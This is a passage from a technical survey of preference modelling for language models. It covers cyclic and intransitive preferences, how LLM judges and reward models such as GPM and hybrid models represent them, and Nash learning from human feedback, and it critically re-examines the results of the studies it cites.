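| B: polished, with a fatal bug | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| C: incomplete | −1 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

In the pooled votes, A beats B only 31% of the time. A model that varies only the judges' sensitivities can only scale or reverse the consensus scores, so it cannot represent the expert's ranking. The low-rank model keeps the expert's ranking, but its consensus also puts the buggy answer first because it averages the judges' scores. With four experts and one generalist, A would come first.

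The model can be identified only if each judge's comparisons connect all the items. The items' average scores across judges must also not all be equal. The two opposed groups in the three-answer example fail this condition because they have no consensus. The directions of disagreement must differ in strength so that the fit can distinguish them. They must also be perpendicular to the consensus, so the model treats any disagreement along the consensus as a difference in sensitivity.

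Yu and colleagues compared held-out accuracy on four collections of LLM judgements.

| Dataset | Low-rank model | Sensitivities only | Plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| MT-Bench | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| UltraFeedback | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| 45-model set | 62% | 61% | 61% |

The gains on the first three datasets are substantial, but disagreement about quality may not fully explain them. The formula doesn't include an order effect, and in *OSCAR*'s tests on the same four collections, position improved prediction far more than sensitivity did. If some models appeared first more often than others, a judge's position bias would look like a preference for those models.

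The low-rank model also gives limited protection against a large biased group. The team added a source that always favoured the same cluster of models and cast about as many votes as all the other judges together. The correlation between the low-rank model's new and original rankings fell to 0.17 on Chatbot Arena, 0.23 on MT-Bench and 0.62 on UltraFeedback. The other two methods did worse on all three datasets. On the 45-model set, every method's correlation was about −0.33.

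### Average, group or individual?

Developers who pool raters' votes are already following something close to the Borda count, perhaps without realising it. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for everyone should instead maximise the average reward across raters. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an arbitrary added constant. Changing these constants can change which response is chosen by a rule such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group, but it doesn't change how the average ranks the responses. Shirali and colleagues also think that one shared model may be preferable on questions of truth or safety, and it is the only option when developers cannot tell which group a user belongs to.

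Anonymous votes do not identify the average reward. Shirali and colleagues' method can approximately correct DPO if each rater labels two comparisons. Even then, the average depends on an assumption about units, because the Bradley–Terry model measures each rater's reward gaps relative to that rater's own inconsistency. A rater who chooses consistently therefore counts for more than one who cares just as much but chooses erratically.

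A developer who wants to protect smaller groups can minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how far its reward falls below what it would get from its own best model. The arbitrary constants cancel in this difference. In Chidambaram and colleagues' simulation with four countries, the largest regret was 1.73 with this method and 3.18 with ordinary DPO. But the analyst chooses the number of groups, and a small group can determine the outcome as easily as a large one. Some groups may want harmful answers, so Shen and colleagues recommend testing each learned head on safety data and disabling those that favour unsafe responses.

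Following each user's own preferences avoids imposing other people's tastes, but it requires several judgements from each user. When a user has given fewer, shrinkage moves their estimated preferences close to the group's, which suits unusual users least, so Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters. Storing rater identities keeps all three options open, because a developer can average individual or group scores later but cannot recover individual or group preferences from a pooled score.

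## Cyclic preferences: how they are measured and what causes them

The Bradley–Terry model places every item on one scale, so it cannot represent a rater who usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles turn up often in paired comparisons, but many come from chance, display order or ties. An analyst needs to know how many cycles to expect from a rater whose preferences lie on one scale before treating them as evidence against the model.

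### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two win rates:

$$P(A \text{ beats } C) \ge \max\big[P(A \text{ beats } B),\; P(B \text{ beats } C)\big]$$

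Both conditions always hold under the Bradley–Terry model. If A's strength is at least B's, and B's is at least C's, then the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either. Win probability rises with the gap, so A is at least as likely to beat C as A is to beat B or B is to beat C. The same argument applies to Thurstone's Case V.

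The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both stricter than weak and strong stochastic transitivity, because they predict a specific probability for the third pair from the other two. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, weak transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, and strong transitivity requires at least 70%. Bradley–Terry predicts 77.8%, and Thurstone's model predicts 78.2%.

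Data can therefore contradict the Bradley–Terry model without containing a cycle. If A beat C 65% of the time, the strong condition would fail, but the ranking A, B, C would still place the favourite higher in every pair. Thurstone's model allows this if impressions of some items vary more than impressions of others. When the weak condition fails, every ranking places the favourite lower in at least one pair.

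### How many cycles chance produces

Both conditions concern probabilities, but analysts see only verdicts. If three answers are equally good and a judge compares each pair once, the three verdicts can come out in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time.

If the answers differ in quality, the chance of a cycle is

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p\,q\,r + (1-p)(1-q)(1-r)$$

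where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the chances that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table gives the result under the Bradley–Terry model when A leads B by the same gap as B leads C.

| Gap between neighbours | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cycle | 25% | 24% | 21% | 13% | 3% |

Collecting more verdicts on each pair makes cycles less likely if the items really differ. With a gap of 0.5, taking the majority of 11 verdicts on each pair lowers the chance of a cycle from 21% to 7%. With equal items, the chance stays at 25% because each majority is still equally likely to favor either item.

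Under the Bradley–Terry model, cycles come only from noise and are equally likely in both directions. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, their log-odds sum to zero, so $pqr = (1-p)(1-q)(1-r)$. A judge who truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would produce more cycles in that direction than in the other.

### Counting circular triads

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed the classic measure in 1940. They called a cycle of three items a circular triad. If a judge compares every pair of $n$ items once, and item $i$ wins $w_i$ comparisons, the number of circular triads is

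$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}$$

The formula works because every set of three items without a cycle contains exactly one item that beat the other two. The sum counts those sets, and the remaining sets are circular. For example, if A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, the win totals are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so $T = 4 - 3 = 1$.

Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of three-item cycles in a judge's choices and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible with $n$ items, which is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for odd $n$ and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for even $n$. A judge with no cycles scores 1, and a judge who chooses at random scores about $3/n$ on average, which is close to zero when $n$ is large.

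*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the coefficient to decisions about who should get help first. Three small open-weight models compared pairs of households seeking homeless services and pairs of patients arriving at an emergency department. The coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of sets of three were circular.

The team found that this rate stayed flat as the number of items grew, whereas it falls steeply in a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced items. They concluded that the models' noise does not behave as Bradley–Terry assumes, but the evidence does not support this because they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from one set of verdicts. A random subset has the same expected share of circular triads as the whole set, whatever produced the verdicts. In their Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, each new item extends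 the scale and so adds many pairs in which one item is much stronger than the other.

When a judge compares every pair once, the number of circular triads cannot be used to test the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, all sets of verdicts with the same win totals are equally likely, and the formula for $T$ gives them all the same number of circular triads. The coefficient shows how clearly a judge separates the items, but a low value could mean that the items are close, that the judge is noisy or that the preferences are cyclic.

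One result hints that noise is not the only cause of cycles. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest consistency of the three models on three of the four datasets, but its rankings agreed best between two runs on all four. If it were simply a noisier judge, it should have had less stable rankings as well as more cycles.

### Splitting comparisons into scores and cycles

With repeated verdicts on each pair, an analyst can measure how strong a cycle is. Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues introduced a method for this, HodgeRank, in 2011. It uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the observed comparisons, and treats the remainder as cyclic. It can work on log-odds, as in this example.

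| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 1.10 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| B over C | 70% | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| C over A | 55% | 0.20 | −0.51 | 0.72 |

The log-odds around the loop sum to 2.15, and the cyclic part is a third of that sum for each pair. The remainder is the score part, which sums to zero around the loop, as log-odds must in a Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic part accounts for 78% of the total squared log-odds, so a ranking would describe these preferences badly.

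With more items, the leftover part itself splits into two components. The curl consists of cycles among three items. The harmonic component consists of longer loops that cannot be broken down into triangles of compared items, and it disappears when raters compare every pair.

The cyclic part is almost never exactly zero in real data, so it needs a standard error. With 100 independent verdicts per pair, the loop sum of 2.15 has a standard error of about 0.38, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a sum that large. With ten verdicts per pair, the standard error is 1.2, and the same win rates would be weak evidence of a cycle.

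### Cycles in LLM judges' verdicts

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares models' answers to the same instruction. For each pair of answers, they averaged the judge's preference probabilities across both display orders. Their hard measure is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models are not transitive. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, then repeated the count without ties.

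| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Only the first large | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the second large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common when the three models were closely matched. The same trend held across all sets of three drawn from 20 models. Noisy judgments along a single scale would also produce this trend.

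The finding that weaker judges are less transitive depends on counting ties. Most violations in the columns that count ties are not cycles. They include the pattern that a tie threshold produces, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. GPT-3.5-Turbo often reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places, so its averages clustered near 0.5, which produced many ties. When ties are excluded, it had fewer violations than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four rows.

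The soft measure predicts each pair's win probability from the other two pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\hat P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\ell_{AC} - \ell_{BC})$$

where $\ell_{AC}$ is the log-odds that A beats C. (The paper's printed formula has the sign reversed.) The measure is the average distance between the predicted and observed probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they match. It was about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo.

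This measure detects any departure from the Bradley–Terry formula, not just cycles. In Xu and colleagues' main example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. These win rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so they contain no cycle. They narrowly fail strong stochastic transitivity, which requires GPT-4o to beat Claude 3 Opus at least 72% of the time. The team found no cycles in the 20 models' overall win rates, but one appeared when they used only one verdict per comparison, with the responses in random order.

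Ties also inflate the highest published figure. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to some group linked by loops of preferences and ties. If a judge ranked ten answers in a clear order but tied each answer with the next, all ten would count as non-transitive, although no three of them would form a cycle of strict preferences. After the team trained a smaller judge on verdicts with the inconsistent ones removed, its non-transitivity rate fell from 64% to 51%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

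### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

A judge can also score each answer on its own, and the analyst can then compare the scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured how often each approach gave intransitive results among three answers on MT-Bench. The ranges cover judging with and without written reasoning.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
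| Pairwise, one verdict per order, then combined | 2.2–2.6% | 21.8–23.4% |
| Pairwise, probabilities averaged over both orders | 0.3–0.7% | 2.3–4.0% |
| Separate scoring, comparing whole score distributions | 0–0.6% | 0–0.1% |

Separate scoring was more transitive, partly because comparisons can never form a cycle when each answer gets a single number. The methods in the last row compare the judge's full probability distributions over scores, which can produce cycles in principle but hardly ever did. The counts include violations involving ties, so Llama's high rate in the first row probably reflects verdicts that contradicted each other when the answers were swapped more than cyclic preferences.

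Nor does transitivity make a judge accurate. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o's best accuracy was 87.3% with pairwise ranking and 85.1% with separate scoring.

### Condorcet's example

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can have cyclic preferences even when no voter does. Suppose three voters rank three options as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

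Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Adding more voters with the same mix of rankings would not remove it.

Such a cycle can be only so strong, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The three win rates therefore cannot sum to more than 200% in any mix of raters with transitive rankings. The win rates in the HodgeRank example, 75%, 70% and 55%, sum to exactly 200%. They would arise if 45% of raters ranked the items A, B, C, 25% ranked them B, C, A, and 30% ranked them C, A, B.

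Overall win rates on a leaderboard can form a cycle even if the judge ranks the answers to each prompt consistently. This happens when model A is better than B on most prompts, B is better than C on most, and C is better than A on most. Combining results across prompts can therefore produce a cycle in the same way as combining votes in an election.

### Cycles in one person's choices

The best-known evidence of cycles within individuals comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 offered students pairs of gambles from a series of five. Each step along the series lowered the prize a little and raised the chance of winning a little. Students tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked nearly the same. They tended to choose the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference in chances was obvious.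 As a result, some students preferred each gamble to the next one in the series but preferred the last to the first.

Tversky selected eight of 18 students because a preliminary session suggested that they chose this way. The experiment therefore shows that such cycles can occur, but not that they are common.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They pointed out that a person who holds different rankings at different moments can resemble Condorcet's electorate, so even a clear failure of weak stochastic transitivity would not prove that the person ever had a cyclic preference. They tested whether the choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings, which for three items means checking that the win rates around the loop sum to no more than 2. After allowing for sampling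 error, the data from many of the studies were consistent with such a mixture.

These studies give little reason to expect strong cycles in an individual's preferences. But they are only indirect evidence about raters comparing long AI-written answers, where accuracy, tone and completeness may each matter more in some pairs than in others.

### Telling the causes apart

Noise, position bias, criteria that change between comparisons, and pooling raters who disagree can all produce the same cycle of three verdicts. To tell these causes apart, an analyst has to change how the comparisons are made.

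| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat each comparison many times | The loop sum approaches zero |
| Position bias | Show each pair in both orders and average the log-odds | The loop sum approaches zero, though it did not in a single order |
| Criteria that change between pairs | Have the same rater judge every pair on one stated criterion | The cycle disappears, though repetition and swapping had not removed it |
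| Pooled disagreement | Analyse each rater, or each type of prompt, separately | The separate preferences are transitive |

Position bias can make cycles very common. Suppose three answers are equally good and the order effect is 2, so the first answer wins 88% of the time. If the judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A, it produces a cycle 68% of the time. If the order of each pair is random, the rate falls to 25%, the same as if each verdict were a coin toss. The cycle rate therefore can't distinguish position bias from noise when each pair is judged once in random order.

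Xu and colleagues examined position bias by checking whether GPT-4-Turbo kept the same preferences on 805 instructions when the answers swapped places. For three closely matched models, it kept them for all three pairs on 217 instructions, and only one of these showed a transitivity violation. The other 588 had 67 violations, or 22 without ties. This does not prove that position bias caused the violations, because close answers make both reversals and chance cycles more likely. But in this comparison, only one instruction supports the team's argument that the judge is inherently cyclic, so there is little sign of stable cycles.

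Asking the judge for written reasoning made its verdicts more consistent when the order of the responses was swapped, but raised the number of violations from 68 to 153, so position bias cannot be the whole explanation. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria for each instruction lowered the number only from 68 to 64, and made no difference when ties were ignored. If the main cause were the judge changing its criteria between comparisons, a fixed checklist should have helped more, although an automatically written checklist may be too vague to settle close cases.

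If cycles are stable, each pair's past win rate should predict new verdicts better than Bradley–Terry scores do. Huang and colleagues tested this with 20 models on MT-Bench, using GPT-5 and an open-weight model as judges. The Bradley–Terry model had slightly lower held-out log loss on average, by 0.001 to 0.007 depending on the judge and the selection of prompts. This is consistent with most of the cycles being noise, but the test could miss weak cycles. The Bradley–Terry model estimates only 19 score differences, while the alternative estimates 190 separate win rates, each from at most a few dozen verdicts. The win rates would therefore predict somewhat worse even if a few of the cycles were real.

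## Models that can represent cycles

Few studies have found strong, stable cycles in preferences, but a model that allows them is the natural way to test for them. Such a model adds one term to the Bradley–Terry log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j + c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ji} = -c_{ij}$$

The new term $c_{ij}$ must change sign when items $i$ and $j$ swap places, or the two win probabilities would not add up to one. A separate $c_{ij}$ for every pair would fit any win rates, so in practice analysts compute each $c_{ij}$ from a few numbers per item.

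### Rock, paper and scissors on a plane

The simplest version gives each item a point $(u_i, v_i)$ on a plane and sets

$$c_{ij} = u_i v_j - v_i u_j$$

This equals the product of the items' distances from the origin and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from $i$ to $j$. Each item therefore beats the items less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise.

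To fit rock, paper and scissors, set all scores to zero and place the items a third of a turn apart, at a distance of 2 from the origin. Rock goes at $(2, 0)$, scissors at $(-1, 1.73)$ and paper at $(-1, -1.73)$. Then

- rock over scissors: $2 \times 1.73 - 0 \times (-1) = 3.46$
- scissors over paper: $(-1)(-1.73) - 1.73 \times (-1) = 3.46$
- paper over rock: $(-1) \times 0 - (-1.73) \times 2 = 3.46$

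Log-odds of 3.46 mean a 97% chance of winning, so each item nearly always beats the next. A Bradley–Terry fit would give all three items the same score and predict a 50% chance of winning for every pair.

A model that combines scores with points can fit preferences that are part ranking and part cycle. In the previous section's HodgeRank example, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 55%. Scores of 0.51, 0.13 and 0 for A, B and C, plus three points spaced evenly around the origin at a distance of 0.91, reproduce all three rates.

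Moving all the points by the same amount changes $c_{ij}$ only by a difference of two scores, so an analyst needs a convention for their position, such as centring them on the origin. *HodgeRank*'s split is unique for the same reason. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains that any table of log-odds divides in exactly one way into score differences and a purely cyclic remainder.

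The extra term can improve the fit even when there is no cycle. If the scores are zero and all the points lie on one side of a line through the origin, the model predicts a consistent ranking, but Bradley–Terry may be unable to match its win rates. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Elo* that real games are typically transitive but have log-odds that are not additive.

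### Blade-chest and multidimensional Elo

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced the blade-chest model in 2016 to predict the results of matches. Each player has a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defence. In the "inner" version,

$$c_{ij} = \text{blade}_i \cdot \text{chest}_j - \text{blade}_j \cdot \text{chest}_i$$

If each vector is a single number, this is the formula above. The "distance" version gives $i$ an advantage if $i$'s blade is closer to $j$'s chest than $j$'s blade is to $i$'s chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) describes how this version represents rock–paper–scissors by placing rock's blade at scissors' chest, scissors' blade at paper's chest and paper's blade at rock's chest. If the distances are squared, as in the original model, the distance version equals twice the inner version plus a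 difference of scores. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) remarks that very little is known about how many dimensions the vectors should have.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) added the same kind of term to Elo ratings and tested it on eight Go programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo. The table shows three of the programs that formed a cycle.

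| Pair | Observed | Elo | Elo with one cyclic plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) beats AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs, and the extended model gave the right one in all three. But both models were compared with the same win rates they were fitted to. Elo fits the 28 pairs among the eight programs with seven free score differences. The extended model adds one plane to the scores and can have up to 18 free parameters, so a much closer fit was almost guaranteed.

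### A cyclic reward model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, brought the idea to reward models. Their general preference model (GPM) reads a prompt $x$ and a response and outputs a vector (an embedding) instead of a single reward. The vector's coordinates form pairs, each giving a point on its own plane, and the log-odds are

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{l} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(u_{il} v_{jl} - v_{il} u_{jl}\big)$$

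The weights $\lambda_l(x)$ depend on the prompt, so different planes can matter for different prompts. Each embedding's length is fixed at 1 to keep training stable. The loss is the usual $-\log\sigma$ of the log-odds that the chosen response wins.

The older way to allow cycles was to train a model that takes both responses as input. Such a model can develop a position bias, which GPM's formula rules out. It also has to run once for each pair, so comparing 32 responses takes 496 runs, while GPM needs 32.

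Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings of each response on four criteria. They labelled A better than B on one criterion, B better than C on a second, and C better than A on a third. GPM predicted 100% of these labels correctly, and Bradley–Terry between 50% and 63%. Bradley–Terry could not have exceeded 67%, because no set of scores can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right. GPM can therefore learn cycles, but these cycles exist only because the labels switch criteria.

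Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a GPM with a single plane cannot represent both a cycle and an item that beats everything in it. For example, suppose a fourth item should beat rock, paper and scissors. The points for those three sum to zero, so the fourth item's log-odds against them also sum to zero, and it cannot beat them all. More planes help, but for any fixed number of planes, there are cycles to which the model cannot add an overall winner.

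Their hybrid model adds the score term back. If the fourth item is at the origin with a score of 4, it beats each of the others 98% of the time. But the hybrid does not fully separate ranking from cycles. In one trained model, the embeddings averaged about $(0.13, -0.51)$ instead of zero, so the part meant to represent cycles also contained some ranking, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Held-out comparisons

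Both teams trained on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested on RewardBench, where a reward model picks the better response. Huang and colleagues also tested on its harder successor, RewardBench 2. The table gives each model type's best result across the embedding sizes tried.

| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B (Zhang) | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
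| RewardBench, Gemma 2B (Huang) | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B (Zhang) | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B (Huang) | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B (Huang) | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B (Huang) | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

GPM's reported gain of 7.4 points over the Bradley–Terry baseline on Gemma shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues retrained that baseline. Most of the original gain therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline.

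The hybrid's lead is consistent but small. On Llama, it beats Bradley–Terry by only 0.9 points on RewardBench 2. With the larger embedding on Llama, removing the prompt-dependent weights or the fixed embedding length raised the score by 0.4 and 0.6 points respectively, though both features are supposed to help. Changes of that size are probably noise. Huang and colleagues emphasize the result on questions with several equally good answers, where the hybrid scored 74.5% and Bradley–Terry 73.5%. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference is apparently one question.

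These benchmarks also cannot show that representing cycles helps, because each question has correct and incorrect responses that a single score could in principle separate perfectly. Any improvement may come from the extra dimensions making the network easier to train.

### Turning cyclic preferences into one list

A leaderboard has to rank items in a single order even if the preferences behind it are cyclic. One approach is to choose the order with the highest likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities that the higher-placed item wins in each pair. Finding that order is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

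*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives a fast, exact method for ordering items when the log-odds can be represented by one vector per item in a single plane, with no separate scores. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which item $i$ has the vector $(s_i, 1)$. The method adds up all the items' vectors and reverses the total to get a "closing" vector. It then sorts all the vectors, including the closing one, anticlockwise by angle and starts the list just after the closing vector.

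Any three items fit on one plane, so we can use the HodgeRank example. One set of points that reproduces its log-odds is A at $(0, 1)$, B at $(-1.10, 0)$ and C at $(0.20, -0.77)$. They sum to $(-0.90, 0.23)$, so the closing vector is $(0.90, -0.23)$. Going anticlockwise from the closing vector gives the order A, B, C, which is 1.9 times as likely as the next most likely order, C, A, B.

The team tried the method on 3,600 small sets of LLM verdicts, each covering seven similar models, one judge and five questions. Cycles appeared in 1,249 of the sets (about 35%), but only 103 of these still had one after the team replaced the log-odds with their closest one-plane approximation. With so few questions per pair, many of the cycles could be noise. On the cyclic sets, the new method's rankings fell short of the best possible order by 44% less than rankings by average log-odds did. This comparison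 used the same verdicts that produced the rankings, so it does not show that the new method predicts future verdicts better.

The method also needs a result for every pair, which many leaderboards lack. Speed rarely matters for short lists, since the standard exact algorithm took less than half a second with 18 items.

### Training when no answer is best

If answers form a cycle, "produce the best answer" has no clear meaning. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace it with a game. Two language models each answer the prompt, and each tries to win the comparison. The goal is a model $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

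$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player's strategy may be to choose at random among several answers. The table shows the game for the HodgeRank example, giving each player a 50% chance of winning when their answers are identical.

| Strategy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
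|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 75% | 45% |
| Always B | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Always C | 55% | 30% | 50% |
| 40% A, 10% B, 50% C | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each answer's share in the last row is proportional to the winning margin between the other two answers. A's share comes from B's 20-point margin over C, B's share from C's 5-point margin over A, and C's share from A's 25-point margin over B.

C has the lowest score but gets the largest share because it is the only answer that beats A. The guarantee can mean winning less often against some opponents. If the opponent picks the three answers equally often, always choosing A wins 57% of the time, while the equilibrium wins only 50%. Someone asking a chatbot a question usually sees only one answer, so it is not obvious that they benefit from protection against the toughest rival.

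The approach is more attractive when one answer beats every other, because the equilibrium is then to always choose that answer. A Bradley–Terry fit may rank a different answer first because that answer beats weak opponents by larger margins.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than reward maximisation does. In their example, three types of rater produce a cycle among three answers. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters, the equilibrium gives the answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, while maximising a Bradley–Terry reward means always giving the first answer. A slight change in the population can switch that choice to the second. But the reward maximisation in this example has no KL penalty. With the penalty that RLHF normally uses, nearly equal rewards also lead to a mixture of answers.

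Adding KL penalties to the game gives it a unique equilibrium, which the Nash-MD algorithm approaches in small steps. Each step compares the model's answers with answers from a blend of the model and the reference model, then raises the probability of answers preferred to the blend's. If each step compared the model only with its current self, the model might circle the equilibrium without converging. In theory, Nash-MD's KL divergence from the equilibrium falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps.

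In a summarisation test judged by PaLM 2, the best Nash-MD model beat an RLHF model 60% of the time, while a model trained by pure self-play beat it 49% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn that the methods used different learned models of preference, so the comparison does not show which method is better. The best Nash-MD model also beat each of the 13 other models in the test, so no cycle among the models included it.

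### Successors to Nash learning

Several later methods simplify the training. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) samples a few answers per prompt, calculates each answer's average win rate against the sample, and raises the probability of answers with high averages. Each answer has a single score within a round, but the method can respond to cycles because the opponents change between rounds. Raheja and Pochhi describe another successor, EGPO, whose final model provably converges to the equilibrium, so developers need not average over earlier models.

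Zhang and colleagues used SPPO and a variant based on log-odds to train a Llama 3 model with GPM rewards and with Bradley–Terry rewards. After three rounds, the models trained with GPM rewards had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval in all four comparisons, but their answers were 17% to 65% longer. After the benchmark's length adjustment, the models trained with Bradley–Terry rewards had higher win rates in all four.

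Huang and colleagues' method changes the weights on the hybrid's two parts during training. With their recommended setting, the score part has a weight of 2 and the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round. By the third round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42.

| Reward used for training (based on Llama 3.1 8B) | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 40.6% |
| GPM | 41.1% |
| Hybrid, constant weights | 40.6% |
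| Hybrid, scores emphasised early | 41.9% |
| Hybrid, cyclic part emphasised early | 38.7% |

The differences are small and give little reason to think that the cyclic part helps. Reducing its weight gave the best result, and increasing it gave a worse result than plain Bradley–Terry. The hybrid did better with a reward model based on Gemma 2B, reaching 44.8% against 40.1% for Bradley–Terry.

### What a plain fit still gives

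A Bradley–Terry fit remains meaningful when preferences are cyclic. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true win rates, as measured by average KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it.

Those weights can decide the winner, as the HodgeRank example shows.

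| Pair | True rate | Fit, all pairs equally common | Fit, A and C compared ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 75% | 58% | 51% |
| B beats C | 70% | 53% | 46% |
| C beats A | 55% | 38% | 53% |
| Fitted order | – | A, B, C | C, A, B |

The raters' preferences are the same in both fits. When each pair is compared equally often, A ranks first because it has the highest average win rate, although it usually loses to C. When most comparisons are between A and C, the fit mainly matches the win rate for that pair, which favors C. A model with a cyclic term could match all three pairwise win rates in either case.

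Pukdee and colleagues also show that Bradley–Terry is exactly right when each training pair's winner is drawn from one source, such as a strong language model, and its loser is drawn independently from another, such as a weak one. A response's true score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the first source's probability of producing it and the second's. Such data have no underlying cyclic pattern for a cyclic term to capture.

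### What the extra term costs

For 20 language models, the Bradley–Terry model has 19 free parameters. One cyclic plane adds 35 more, and a fully general cyclic part adds 171. By the approximation used earlier for DIAL, each extra parameter raises the expected held-out log loss per vote by about $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of votes. Leaving out a cyclic effect of size $c$ raises the same loss by about $c^2/8$ when contests are close.

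If the typical cyclic effect is 0.1 in log-odds, which turns a 50% contest into a 52.5% one, adding a single plane starts to be worthwhile at around 14,000 votes. If the effect is 0.5, about 560 votes are enough. The extra term is therefore practical for a large leaderboard, but usually not for a small human study unless a strong prior keeps the cyclic part near zero.

Position bias can produce an apparent cycle that more votes will not remove. If a judge with this bias always sees three equally good answers in the circular order described in the previous section, the cyclic model fits the resulting win rates perfectly as a rock–paper–scissors pattern. None of the cyclic models described here has a term for display order. Analysts should add one, and show each pair in both orders, before interpreting $c_{ij}$ as a preference.

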